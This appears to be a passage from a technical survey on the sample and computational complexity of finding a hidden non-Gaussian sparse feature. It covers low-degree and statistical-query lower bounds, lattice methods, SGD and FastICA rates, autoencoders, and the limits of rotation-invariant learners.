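The lower bounds concern *detection*, the task of deciding whether the data contain a hidden feature or are Gaussian in every direction. Detection is no harder than recovery when n is at least a constant times d, because one can test the coefficient list that a recovery algorithm estimates. The test divides the sum of the list's absolute values by its Euclidean length. This ratio is about √(2n/π) for a Gaussian list and √θ times that for a Bernoulli–Gaussian list. So if no efficient algorithm can detect the feature, none can recover it accurately.

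A *low-degree polynomial* algorithm detects a feature by computing a polynomial in the nd entries of the data and reporting a feature if the value is large. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* describes the general approach as measuring a task's difficulty by the smallest degree that solves it. The standard score is the *low-degree advantage*, the largest possible ratio between a polynomial's average on data with a feature and its root-mean-square value on pure noise. Mao and Wein proved that if dθ exceeds √n by a large enough power of log n, the advantage is at most 2 for every degree up to a fixed power of log n, so no polynomial of those degrees reliably distinguishes data with a feature from pure noise.

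This also rules out a large class of spectral methods. If the entries of a matrix M are polynomials in the data, then the trace of M^(2k) is also a polynomial, and for k around log n it closely tracks the largest eigenvalue. So replacing the matrix in the method above with another of this kind cannot improve on (dθ)² by more than logarithmic factors, at least if the test must have a very small error rate on pure noise.

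*Statistical-query* algorithms, another family, have no access to individual samples. Each query specifies a function of one sample, with values between 0 and 1, and returns the function's average with an error that may be about as large as that of an average over n samples. *SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem* (Ding and Hua, 2023) proves that when the coefficient is 0 or ±1/√θ, with θ well above 1/√d, and n is slightly below (dθ)², detection takes more queries than any power of d. The proof uses a low-degree calculation and a known near-equivalence between the two frameworks, so the two results are not independent evidence.

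Some earlier statistical-query lower bounds did not apply to sparse coefficients because they required a finite chi-squared distance from the Gaussian. That distance is infinite whenever a coefficient takes an exact value, such as zero, with positive probability. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions*, removed this condition and proved near-optimal bounds from matching moments alone.

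These theorems describe growth rates. Auddy and Yuan's lower bound for estimating a whole dictionary with low-degree polynomials applies when n is below a constant times d²/(log d)¹⁰, but d²/(log d)¹⁰ is less than 1 at d = 1,000. The theorems also do not rule out other kinds of algorithm. Mao and Wein conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm recovers a Bernoulli–Gaussian feature when n ≪ (dθ)², but they did not prove a low-degree bound for recovery itself.

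*SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a related task, certifying that a random subspace contains no sparse vector. The algorithm works under the same condition, dθ ≪ √n, up to a small power of d.

### Noiseless discrete coefficients

If the coefficients take exact, evenly spaced values, an efficient algorithm can recover the feature from only d + 1 samples. Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* for coefficients such as ±1, or 0 and ±1/√θ. For ±1 coefficients, the previous best efficient methods needed about d² samples, which at d = 1,000 is about a million samples instead of 1,001.

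The algorithm starts from the fact that any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent. It can therefore compute numbers λᵢ, not all zero, such that λ₁x₁ + … + λ_{d+1}x_{d+1} = 0. Taking the inner product with v gives

λ₁s₁ + … + λ_{d+1}s_{d+1} = 0,

an equation that no longer contains v. The λᵢ are known, and the sᵢ are whole numbers, up to a known scale.

For example, take ±1 coefficients in two dimensions and the samples x₁ = (0.2, 1.1), x₂ = (−1.56, −0.08) and x₃ = (0.84, 0.62). These satisfy λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃x₃ = 0 with λ = (−0.9, 0.8, 1.7). Apart from an overall flip, the four possible sign patterns give λ-weighted sums of 1.6, −1.8, 3.4 and 0. Only (1, −1, 1) gives zero, so these are the coefficients. Solving v·x₁ = 1 and v·x₂ = −1 then gives v = (0.6, 0.8).

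In 1,000 dimensions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sign patterns. The algorithm avoids trying them all by turning the equation into a search for an unusually short vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) method finds that vector in polynomial time. LLL is neither a low-degree polynomial nor a statistical-query algorithm, so its success does not contradict the theorems, but it does show that a problem can be solvable in polynomial time even when both of those families fail.

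The method fails if the coefficients have small errors. In *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021), Diakonikolas and Kane independently found a version that uses 2d samples and tolerates noise only if it is exponentially small in d. Zadik and colleagues point out that a closely related problem with more noise is hard if certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers.

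The method also fails for Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients, whose nonzero values vary continuously. This is partly why Mao and Wein chose that distribution for their lower bound. They had first proved a matching bound for coefficients of 0 and ±1/√θ, but omitted it after the lattice algorithms appeared.

### Failures of low-degree predictions

The low-degree method relies on a conjecture that Samuel Hopkins stated in 2018. He conjectured that, for noisy and sufficiently symmetric problems, a bounded advantage at degrees somewhat above log n rules out every polynomial-time algorithm. He also proposed that higher degrees correspond to longer running times. Lattice reduction did not refute the conjecture, which applies only to problems where a constant amount of fresh noise has been added to the data. The single-feature model contains Gaussian noise, but none of it lies along v, and a little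 noise there would defeat LLL.

Both versions are false. In *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) used error-correcting codes to build random graphs that polynomials cannot distinguish from noise, even at degrees close to the number of vertices n. But an algorithm can distinguish them in time n^(O(log n)), which is slower than polynomial but far faster than the conjecture allowed. In *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, Songtao Mao (2026) constructed graphs for which the advantage is exactly zero up to degrees well above log n, although a test based on the rank of a matrix succeeds in time proportional to n². The test still works with a small constant rate of noise.

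Those graphs were designed as counterexamples. In *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026) found that the method also fails on a more natural problem, though one outside Hopkins's exact conditions. A small fraction of the samples lie on a hidden line or at the origin, and the rest are spread out so that low-degree polynomials can barely distinguish the data from the unstructured case. A simple algorithm solves the problem by looking for a few samples that are close to linearly dependent, and it tolerates noise.

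That trick does not work for a single sparse feature. The inactive samples lie in the subspace perpendicular to v, which has d − 1 dimensions, so finding that subspace through a linear dependence would take d samples that are all inactive. With d = 1,000 and θ = 0.1, the probability that 1,000 random samples are all inactive is about 10⁻⁴⁶.

None of these counterexamples gives a faster way to find a Bernoulli–Gaussian feature, and (dθ)² remains the best known threshold for efficient algorithms when θ is above 1/√d. But the lower bounds are now weaker evidence about all efficient algorithms, because Hopkins's noise and symmetry conditions do not ensure that the low-degree prediction is reliable.

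## Training a single neuron to find the feature without labels

A single artificial neuron is the smallest network that could find the feature in the single-feature model, x = sv + g. It computes the projection w·x, where w is a weight vector that training keeps at length 1. Training on unlabelled data raises or lowers the average of G(w·x), where G is a *contrast function*, such as the fourth power, whose average depends on how non-Gaussian the projection is. For a fixed coefficient distribution with nonzero excess kurtosis, efficient algorithms need about d² samples. Gradient descent from random weights usually needs more, because it starts at an overlap of about 1/√d with v, where the loss is almost flat.

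### The loss in powers of the overlap

Let α = w·v, so that the overlap is the size of α. The projection is then w·x = αs + √(1 − α²)z, where z is a standard Gaussian variable independent of s. The average of G(w·x) therefore depends on w only through α. The Hermite polynomials turn it into a power series. The first four are

He₁(t) = t, He₂(t) = t² − 1, He₃(t) = t³ − 3t, He₄(t) = t⁴ − 6t² + 3.

Averaging Heₖ(w·x) over z leaves αᵏHeₖ(s). If gₖ is the average of G(z)Heₖ(z) for a standard Gaussian z, the average of G(w·x) is

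L(α) = g₀ + g₁E[He₁(s)]α + g₂E[He₂(s)]α²/2 + g₃E[He₃(s)]α³/6 + g₄E[He₄(s)]α⁴/24 + …

The first three terms after the constant vanish, each for its own reason. E[He₁(s)] is the mean of the coefficient, which is zero. E[He₂(s)] is its variance minus 1, and whitening makes that zero. E[He₃(s)] is the third moment minus three times the mean, which is zero for a symmetric coefficient. But E[He₄(s)] = E[s⁴] − 3 is the excess kurtosis κ, so

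L(α) = constant + g₄κα⁴/24 + higher powers.

With G(t) = t⁴ the series stops there, and L(α) = 3 + κα⁴.

The *information exponent* is the order of the first nonzero term after the constant, which is 4 here. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced it as the quantity that governs how long SGD takes. Ricci and colleagues computed its value here for whitened data and the two contrast functions that FastICA normally uses, −exp(−t²/2) and log cosh.

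The exponent depends on the data. Without whitening, a feature with extra variance gives an exponent of 2. The earlier example coefficient, which is zero two-thirds of the time and ±√3 otherwise, has no excess kurtosis, and its exponent is 6. A skewed coefficient has a third-order term, but a symmetric contrast function can't use it because g₃ is zero for such a function.

### The search phase

The slope of κα⁴ is 4κα³. At α = 0.1, the typical start for d = 100, the slope is 0.004κ, and at α = 0.5 it is 125 times larger. With unlimited data, very small steps and positive κ, the overlap α grows at the rate 4κα³ and takes a time of about d/(8κ) to become sizeable. The first doubling takes three-quarters of that time. If the exponent were 2 instead of 4, the slope would be proportional to α, so the overlap would grow exponentially and the time would be proportional only to log d.

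Real samples make the search phase much longer. In *online* SGD, each step uses one new sample, whose gradient has length about √d and points almost entirely in irrelevant directions. Roughly, ignoring constants, a step of size η adds ηα³ to the overlap α. It also adds a random vector of length η√d, and rescaling w to length 1 then shrinks the overlap by a fraction of about η²d. For a net gain, η has to be below about α²/d, which is 1/d² at the start. At that step size, each step adds about d^(−7/2) to the overlap, so gaining another 1/√d takes around d³ steps.

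Ben Arous and colleagues proved that for an exponent k of 3 or more, the search phase takes about d^(k−1) samples, up to logarithms. The rest of training takes only about d samples, whatever the exponent. For the whitened single-feature model, Ricci and colleagues conclude that d³ log² d samples are enough for the overlap to approach 1, but a constant times d³ is not. So at d = 100, training needs a million or more samples, nearly all of them to leave the starting point.

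### FastICA

Aapo Hyvärinen and Erkki Oja introduced FastICA in 1997. Buchanan and colleagues describe it as a fixed-point method for finding one direction of maximum kurtosis at a time, with deflation to obtain the rest. Each step uses a whole batch of whitened samples to compute

w̃ = average of x·G′(w·x) − (average of G″(w·x))·w

and then rescales w̃ to length 1.

The contrast G(t) = t⁴/4 shows why this can work so quickly. With unlimited data, the first average is 3w + κα³v. The second average is 3, so subtracting 3w leaves κα³v. After rescaling, the neuron points exactly along the feature after one step, however small α was. Ricci and colleagues proved a version of this for the usual contrast functions: with unlimited data, the overlap after one step approaches 1 as d grows. They also showed that without the second term the overlap stays near 1/√d. Hyvärinen and Oja included that term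 to speed up convergence near the solution, but it also gets the algorithm out of the search phase.

The same subtraction is a disadvantage when data are limited. An average over n samples has an error of length about √(d/n), spread over all directions. The useful part, κα³v, has a length of about d^(−3/2) at the start, so it exceeds the error only when n is above about d⁴. With less data, the step replaces the old w with mostly noise. SGD keeps its current weights and can build up many tiny gains, so about d³ samples are enough.

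Ricci and colleagues' theorem on the first step agrees with this estimate. With about d⁴ samples, the overlap approaches 1. With d^(4−δ) samples, for δ between 0 and 1, the squared overlap is at most on the order of d^(−δ). With between d² and d³ samples, the step leaves the overlap at the random level, up to logarithmic factors.

The simulations used d = 50, which gives a starting overlap of 0.14, and drew a fresh batch for each of four steps. With d^3.2 samples per batch, about 270,000, the overlap rose slowly and varied a lot between runs. For this batch size, the theorem limits the overlap after the first step to about 0.2 if the unknown constant is 1. Later steps, which the theorem does not cover, can increase the overlap further. A run at d = 25 that used the same samples at every step gave similar results.

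### Smoothing the loss

SGD can reach the d² rate if the loss is less flat at the start. Ricci and colleagues adapted a smoothing method that Alex Damian and colleagues had developed for labelled data. Instead of evaluating G at w, it averages G over unit vectors at a fixed angle to w:

(w + λz)/√(1 + λ²),

where z is a random unit vector perpendicular to w. The best choice is λ = d^(1/4). At d = 100, this is 3.2, so the method probes directions 72 degrees away from w.

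Some of these probes are closer to the feature than w is, and some are farther away. Averaging their fourth powers gives a term proportional to α², so the slope near zero becomes proportional to α instead of α³. At the start, this slope is smaller than the original by a factor of about λ², but the noise shrinks even more. Two random probes overlap by only about 1/λ², so their irrelevant contributions largely cancel. Ignoring constants, at d = 100 the slope falls by a factor of 10 and the length of the noise by a factor of 100.

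The noise cancels this much only with a suitable contrast function, such as He₄, for which the correlation between the slopes at two probes is the cube of their overlap. If G also has a t² component, the correlation is the overlap itself, and much less of the noise cancels. The t² component carries no information, since whitened data have the same variance in every direction. Both usual contrast functions have a t² component, and the smoothed method still needs about d³ samples with either one.

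The smoothing theorem generally gives the optimal rate only when the contrast function's exponent (the order of its first nonzero gₖ after g₀) equals the information exponent of the loss. The experimenter therefore has to know which moment of the hidden coefficient first differs from a Gaussian's. Ricci and colleagues say that such tuning cannot be done in practice, but they also remark that He₄ amounts to the excess kurtosis, the most classical measure of non-Gaussianity. He₄ and t⁴ − 3 have the same average on whitened data, but they differ on individual samples. The exponent of t⁴ − 3 is 2 because it lacks the −6t² term that removes the uninformative part.

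In simulations at d = 40, smoothed SGD with He₄ recovered the feature with on the order of d² samples, while plain SGD with −exp(−t²/2) needed on the order of d³. Neither succeeded with a number of samples proportional to d.

The table compares the rates at d = 100. It leaves out constants and logarithms, although the log² d factor for plain SGD is already 21.

| Method | Samples | At d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
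| Unlimited computation | d | 100 |
| Smoothed SGD with He₄ | d² | 10,000 |
| Smoothed SGD with a usual contrast function | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| Plain online SGD | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| FastICA, recovery in one step | d⁴ | 100,000,000 |

### Sparse coefficients

These experiments mainly used the ±1 coefficient, which is not sparse. The theorems on FastICA and smoothing require a finite chi-squared distance from the Gaussian, so they exclude Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients, whose exact zeros make the distance infinite. Some early statistical-query bounds excluded them too. Adding noise would remove the exact zeros, but when θ is below ½ and the noise is weak, the tails are still too heavy for the distance to be finite. The distance is also infinite for the Laplace distribution, but FastICA followed the same pattern in simulations with Laplace coefficients, with larger fluctuations.

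The exponent should be the same for sparse coefficients, because it depends only on the first few moments. For a symmetric coefficient with nonzero kurtosis in whitened data, it is 4 regardless of sparsity. Sparsity does change the size of the α⁴ term. Including κ in the rough calculations above divides the number of samples by κ², giving d³/κ² for SGD and d⁴/κ² for FastICA. Going from the ±1 coefficient (κ = −2) to a Bernoulli–Gaussian one with θ = 0.1 (κ = 27) would then reduce the number of samples needed about 180-fold, although it would still grow as d³ or d⁴ for a fixed θ. This estimate is heuristic and is least reliable for very sparse features, because at θ = 0.01 and d = 100 an active coefficient already contributes as much to the initial projection as all the Gaussian directions together.

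Large coefficients also limit the step size, as *Learning Rate Should Scale Inversely with High-Order Data Moments* (2025) states for a single direction. *Learnability and Competition in High-Dimensional Multi-Component ICA* (Genç, Demir and Doğan, 2026) extends the theory to several neurons kept perpendicular to one another during training. With a cubic update, the largest stable learning rate depends on the fourth and sixth moments of the coefficients, and the number of recoverable features falls in steps as the rate increases. A Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficient has a sixth moment of 15/θ², or 1,500 at θ = 0.1, compared with 15 for a Gaussian. So a sparse feature provides a stronger signal but may need smaller steps.

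Genç and colleagues also found that when two neurons start near the same feature, only one learns it and the other has to turn toward a different feature, which slows training. But their plotted runs start from overlaps of 0.3, so they show learning after the search phase. Their synthetic coefficients were mixtures of ±1 and uniform variables, so applying the result to sparse coefficients is an extrapolation.

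The sign of the kurtosis also matters, because training should maximize the fourth power for a sparse coefficient and minimize it for the ±1 coefficient. Maximizing the squared difference between L and its value for Gaussian data would avoid this choice, but Ricci and colleagues point out that squaring doubles the information exponent, to 8, and makes the objective even flatter at the start.

### FastICA and convolutional networks on images

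FastICA does better on photographs than these rates suggest. Ricci and colleagues ran it from 20 random starts on whitened ImageNet patches. The test loss stayed near its initial value with 2d patches but fell clearly from the start with 2d² patches, where the theory for one hidden feature would still predict a long search phase.

Ricci and colleagues considered several explanations. Photographs have nonzero third moments, which would lower the exponent to 3, but FastICA's symmetric contrast functions can't detect them. They confirmed this with a coefficient that is 0 with probability 1/2, −1 with probability 1/3 and 2 with probability 1/6. Its distribution is skewed but has no excess kurtosis, and FastICA did not find the feature. Heavy tails alone did not explain the result either, since the Laplace simulations followed the theory.

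The most plausible explanation is that images are unusually non-Gaussian. Ricci and colleagues measured the ratio of the fourth moment of patches along filters found by FastICA to the fourth moment along random directions. This ratio is 2 for a Laplace coefficient. For images, it appears to settle slowly at a higher value as the patches get larger. Photographs may also contain many non-Gaussian directions, in which case a random start would be closer to the nearest one than in the single-feature model.

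Practitioners also rarely run FastICA in the full space. They first keep the leading principal components, often a quarter of the dimensions. *Reduce and Conquer*, a later workshop paper by Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, reports that on ImageNet even a fixed number of components is enough to obtain non-Gaussian directions. The paper also proves that, for a synthetic model with such a subspace, FastICA recovers the most non-Gaussian direction from a number of samples proportional to the full dimension. PCA narrows the search to a small subspace, and FastICA searches only within it. This works only if the feature lies among the high-variance directions, so it does not help when the data are already white.

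First-layer kurtosis rose sharply early in training in three convolutional image-recognition networks, AlexNet, ResNet18 and DenseNet121. Ricci and colleagues took 50 snapshots of each network. For every first-layer filter, they projected random image patches onto the weights, rescaled the responses to variance 1 and computed the excess kurtosis. In AlexNet, rough versions of the edge-like Gabor filters appeared during the rise and sharpened over the rest of training. The finished filters resembled Olshausen and Field's, as well as those a neuron learned from 100,000 unlabeled patches by online SGD.

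The timing fits a long search phase followed by rapid alignment. *Reduce and Conquer* adds that the networks converge to the leading principal subspace before, or at the same time as, they learn non-Gaussian directions. But these results don't show that the networks learn those directions because they are non-Gaussian. The networks were trained to classify, and an edge filter gives heavy-tailed responses to photographs however it was learned, so the rise in kurtosis could be a consequence of learning edges for some other reason.

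*ICA Lens* (2026) compares directions in the internal activations of three language models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million token positions. Projections onto random directions were close to Gaussian, those onto sparse autoencoder directions were less Gaussian, and those onto ICA directions were the least Gaussian. ICA selects for non-Gaussianity, so its result mainly confirms that the optimisation worked. The result for sparse autoencoders is more informative because their training does not optimise that measure directly, but neither result shows that the method found true features.

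### Learned weights and fixed random weights

A network might not need to change its first-layer weights if a large enough set of random directions were sufficient. Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, using a labelled task of distinguishing samples with a hidden feature from purely Gaussian ones. They call the data the *spiked cumulant model*, where the spike is the direction v. Cumulants are combinations of moments, and those above second order are zero for a Gaussian. Ricci and colleagues later used the same whitened model without labels.

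Székely and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 5d hidden neurons and compared them with *random features*, a method that leaves the first layer at random values and trains only the output weights. When v had extra variance, the networks learned the task from about d samples per class and random features from about d². After whitening, the networks needed at least about d² samples per class. Random features did no better than chance at that sample size, because they can learn only a quadratic approximation from d² samples and distinguishing the two classes takes a fourth-order function of the data.

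In a further test on synthetic images with sharp edges, at d = 20, the first layer was made progressively harder to move. The network whose weights moved least did not learn the task even with 20,000 samples. So learning the directions matters a great deal when the information is only in the fourth moments.

The d² result doesn't contradict the d³ rate for SGD, which applies to one neuron that sees each sample once. Székely and colleagues used many neurons and labels. (Their theory also supports the role of κ² above. Their lower bound on how well low-degree polynomials can detect the feature depends on the kurtosis and the sample size through κ²n/d².)

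### A one-unit autoencoder and a hidden direction

So far, the neuron has had to find the feature from the feature's own fourth moment, but a second direction can make this much easier. Bardone and Goldt (2024) proved in *Sliding Down the Stairs* that, with labels, one neuron needs about d³ samples to find v in isolation but only about d log² d if v's coefficient is positively correlated with that of a direction visible in the covariance. However, this correlation is also visible in the covariance, so PCA can use it too.

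Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, removed the correlation but kept a dependence, and used no labels. The data contain two perpendicular directions,

x = ru + sv + g.

The visible direction u has extra variance, while whitening hides v. The coefficients r and s are uncorrelated, but s depends on r. In the main example, r is Gaussian and the hidden coefficient is not sparse. Before noise and whitening, the hidden coefficient is −√2 when |r| is below 0.67 and +√2 otherwise. Its average product with r is zero by symmetry, but its average product with r² is nonzero.

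The network is an *autoencoder*, which learns to reconstruct its input. It has one hidden unit with output σ(w·x), where σ is a fixed activation function, and it reconstructs x as σ(w·x)w. If w has length 1 and z = w·x, the squared error is

‖x − σ(z)w‖² = ‖x‖² + σ(z)² − 2zσ(z).

Only the last two terms depend on w. The autoencoder is therefore another neuron with a contrast function, G(z) = σ(z)² − 2zσ(z), which training minimizes. For the linear activation σ(z) = z, G(z) = −z², so training finds the direction of greatest variance, as PCA does.

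For suitable nonlinear activations, learning has two stages. First, the overlap with u, α_u, grows exponentially because of the extra variance and becomes sizeable in a time proportional to log d. Second, this growing overlap pulls the weights toward v, which avoids the long search phase. The pull arises because the dependence between r and s adds a term proportional to α_u²α_v to the loss, where α_v is the overlap with v. The slope of this term in α_v is proportional to α_u². If the average product of s and r² is also zero, but that of s and r³ is not, the pull is proportional to α_u³.

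Whether an activation works depends on the Hermite terms in G. The table gives predictions for gradient descent with unlimited data. For ReLU and tanh, "No" means that learning fails for at least some coefficient distributions of that type.

| Activation | Finds u | Finds v if E[r²s] ≠ 0 | Finds v if only E[r³s] ≠ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Yes | No | No |
| Quadratic | No | No | No |
| ReLU | Yes | Yes | No |
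| tanh | Yes | No | Yes |
| ELU, Swish, sigmoid, GELU | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle column requires a third-order term in G, and the last column requires a fourth-order term. With tanh, G is symmetric and so has no third-order term, which is the same limitation FastICA has. With ReLU, which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, G is −z² for positive z and 0 for negative z. Its symmetric part is −z²/2, so it has no fourth-order term. The quadratic activation fails altogether because it makes directions with extra variance worse.

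Conde Mendes and colleagues estimate that online SGD would need about d log d samples in the successful cases, but they leave the proof for SGD to future work. At d = 100, this is about 460 samples, ignoring constant factors, compared with a million for an isolated feature. They also trained the autoencoder on finite datasets at d = 2,000, with sample sizes proportional to d. As predicted, ReLU and ELU units found v in the main example, while linear and rescaled tanh units did not. The nonlinear units needed more samples than the linear one to find u.

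"Finding" v here means only that the neuron's overlap with v stays above zero as d grows. A unit vector cannot align fully with two perpendicular directions. If its overlap with u is 0.8, its overlap with v is at most 0.6. The trained neuron is therefore a mixture of the two features, and a method for recovering each feature would still have to separate them.

The linear autoencoder has the lowest reconstruction error, even though it misses v. Since σ² − 2zσ = (σ − z)² − z², a nonlinear autoencoder's error equals the linear one's for the same w plus (σ(z) − z)², which is never negative. Conde Mendes and colleagues then used the learned weights to predict the sign of v·x for new samples. The linear autoencoder's weights predicted it no better than chance, but those of the nonlinear autoencoders that had found v did much better. Lower loss did not always mean better prediction even among nonlinear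 units, since ReLU had a higher test loss than ELU but predicted the sign more accurately once there were enough samples.

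## Learning a sparse feature from labels

Labels can give a network extra information about a hidden direction. In the simplest supervised case, the label is one of the d input coordinates. The learner gets n samples of x with the label y = x₁, but isn't told which coordinate determines the label. In vector form, y = e₁·x with e₁ = (1, 0, …, 0), so e₁ is the direction to find.

"Sparse" is meant here as in sparse PCA: the direction itself has few nonzero entries, while the inputs can be ordinary Gaussian vectors.

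When the label equals one of the d coordinates of a random ±1 input, each sample rules out about half of the remaining wrong coordinates, so on the order of log₂ d samples are enough to find the right one (10 for d = 1,024). A fully connected network trained by gradient descent needs a number of samples proportional to d, because its training procedure does not depend on how the coordinate axes are oriented.

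### Rotation-invariant algorithms

Suppose we apply the same rotation Q to all the training and test inputs and leave the labels unchanged. A learning algorithm is *rotation-invariant* if its predictions stay the same for every Q. If the algorithm starts from random weights, the distribution of its predictions must stay the same.

Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020), in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, proved that gradient descent is rotation-invariant on any network with a fully connected first layer and Gaussian starting weights. The network's output depends on the input x only through the products wⱼ·x, where wⱼ is the weight vector of the j-th first-layer neuron. The proof compares a run on the original data with a run on data rotated by Q, in which the first-layer weights start at Qwⱼ instead of wⱼ.

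1. Rotations preserve inner products, so (Qwⱼ)·(Qx) = wⱼ·x. Every neuron starts with the same input in both runs.
2. For one sample, the gradient with respect to wⱼ is δⱼx, where the number δⱼ depends only on the label, the products and the later weights. All of these are the same in both runs, so the second run's gradient is δⱼQx, the first run's gradient rotated by Q.
3. After the step, the second run's first-layer weights are again Q times the first run's, and the later layers are identical. The same argument covers every further step.
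4. The first network's prediction for x therefore equals the second network's prediction for Qx. Under Gaussian initialization Qwⱼ has the same distribution as wⱼ, so starting from Qwⱼ is no different from an ordinary random start.

The proof works for any depth and any differentiable activation functions. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared length of the weights, is also rotation-invariant. Convolutional layers, an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, and optimizers that rescale each weight's step separately all break the invariance.

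### The lower bound without noise

The idea that this invariance increases the number of samples a learner needs is older. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, showed that logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty needs a number of samples that grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant inputs, and gave a lower bound on the number that rotation-invariant learners need. Li, Zhang and Arora (2021), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, summarized Ng's insight as the idea that such a learner has to learn every rotated version of a task at once. They constructed a classification task on which every rotation-invariant learner needs about d² samples, while a two-layer convolutional network needs a number that does not depend on d.

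For a label that copies one coordinate, Warmuth and colleagues gave a short proof. The inputs are the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of ±1 entries whose rows are perpendicular. For d = 4, they are

(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1).

Flip the sign of each row at random, so that the first coordinate, which is also the label, becomes a fair coin flip. Because the rows are perpendicular and have length 2, some rotation turns them into (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0) and so on. A rotation-invariant learner makes the same predictions on the rotated data, where the samples it has seen contain no information about the labels of the others. Its best prediction for an unseen sample is 0, with a squared error of 1. Even if it is perfect on the n samples it has seen, its average squared error over all d samples is at least

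1 − n/d.

With d = 1,024 and n = 512, the error is at least ½, and always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. For Gaussian inputs the bound is weaker, (1 − n/d)².

In a separate argument, Warmuth and colleagues average over the d possible target coordinates. They show that two-layer fully connected linear networks have an error of at least 1 − (2n + 1)/d for any initialization, so better starting weights don't solve the problem.

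The bound 1 − n/d must fall to zero at n = d, because with d linearly independent samples the equations y = w·x have a single solution, and linear regression finds it despite being rotation-invariant.

### The lower bound with noisy labels

Most applications have more samples than input dimensions. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2025), in *How rotation invariant algorithms are fooled by noise on sparse targets*, proved that rotation-invariant learners remain at a disadvantage there if the labels are noisy. The label is now x₁ plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The n = md samples consist of m copies of a random set of d perpendicular inputs, each of length √d, with fresh label noise in every copy. If the learned weights are ŵ, the error is ‖ŵ − e₁‖², which equals the squared prediction error beyond the unavoidable σ². For every rotation-invariant algorithm, the expected error is at least

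((d − 1)/d) · σ²/(σ² + m).

When σ² = 1 and d is large, the bound is about ½ for m = 1 (n = d) and about 0.1 for m = 9. An error of 0.01 requires about 99d samples.

The proof averages over all rotations of the problem. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (preprint, 2024) gives it in full. The input distribution is rotationally symmetric, so a rotation-invariant learner has the same expected error whether the target is e₁ or any other unit vector. Its expected error on e₁ therefore equals its average error when the target w is drawn uniformly from the sphere. No learner can beat the Bayes-optimal one on that average, so the Bayes-optimal learner's average error is a lower bound on the rotation-invariant learner's error on e₁.

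We can estimate the optimal error one coordinate at a time. Before any data arrive, wᵢ has variance 1/d. The md samples provide an estimate of wᵢ with noise variance σ²/(md). If both distributions were Gaussian, the best strategy would be to shrink the estimate toward zero, with an expected squared error of

(1/d) · (σ²/md) / (1/d + σ²/md) = (1/d) · σ²/(σ² + m).

Summing over d coordinates gives σ²/(σ² + m). The factor (d − 1)/d corrects for the fact that the entries of a random unit vector are not quite Gaussian, since their squares must add up to 1.

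Gradient descent reaches this limit. In this setup, with small steps, it moves from zero in a straight line toward the least-squares solution e₁ + ζ, where ζ is noise spread over all d coordinates with a squared length of about σ²/m. Stopping a fraction c of the way along gives an error of about

(1 − c)² + c²σ²/m,

and the smallest possible value of this is σ²/(σ² + m). With σ² = m = 1, the best place to stop is halfway. A learner that knew the target was sparse would discard the small entries of ζ. A rotation-invariant learner can't, because in a rotated version of the problem the true target also has many small entries.

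Recovery is possible despite the bound. For large d, the overlap of the least-squares solution with e₁ is about 1/√(1 + σ²/m). With σ² = 1, the overlap is 0.71 for m = 1 and 0.95 for m = 9, so a number of samples proportional to d is enough to find the direction.

The repeated inputs are a technical convenience. Warmuth and colleagues also proved a bound for independent samples from any rotationally symmetric distribution, including a Gaussian. That bound depends similarly on σ² and m but has a smaller constant.

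### Product weights and multiplicative updates

A small change to a linear neuron lets it escape the bound. Replace each weight wᵢ with a product uᵢvᵢ and train the two factors by gradient descent. The neuron can still represent exactly the same functions, but it learns differently. If gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to wᵢ, the slopes for uᵢ and vᵢ are gᵢvᵢ and gᵢuᵢ, so with small steps wᵢ changes at the rate

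−(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)gᵢ.

A weight with small factors changes very slowly at first, then faster as it grows. Warmuth and colleagues call a network with such factored weights a *spindly network*, because a chain of two connections links each input to the output.

*Multiplicative updates* have almost the same effect without the extra factors. Ordinary gradient descent subtracts ηgᵢ from wᵢ, where η is the step size, whereas a multiplicative update multiplies wᵢ by exp(−ηgᵢ). To allow negative weights, the algorithm keeps two positive numbers for each coordinate and uses their difference as the weight. Neither multiplicative updates nor gradient descent on the extra factors is rotation-invariant, because how fast each weight changes depends on its size along a particular axis.

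Suppose all the factors start small. The target value for the weight w₁ is near 1, so w₁ grows exponentially and becomes large in a time proportional to log d. The targets for the other weights are the noise values ζᵢ, which are on the order of σ/√(md). These weights grow far more slowly and are still close to zero when w₁ reaches its target.

Warmuth and colleagues proved that after 4√d steps, the error of the product network is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

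33σ² ln(2d/δ)/(4md),

plus a term that is exponentially small in √d. This is better than the rotation-invariant bound by a factor on the order of d/log d. An approximate multiplicative update has nearly the same guarantee. *Priming*, a third method, fits least squares first, multiplies each input by its fitted weight and then runs ridge regression. Its bound doesn't have the factor log d.

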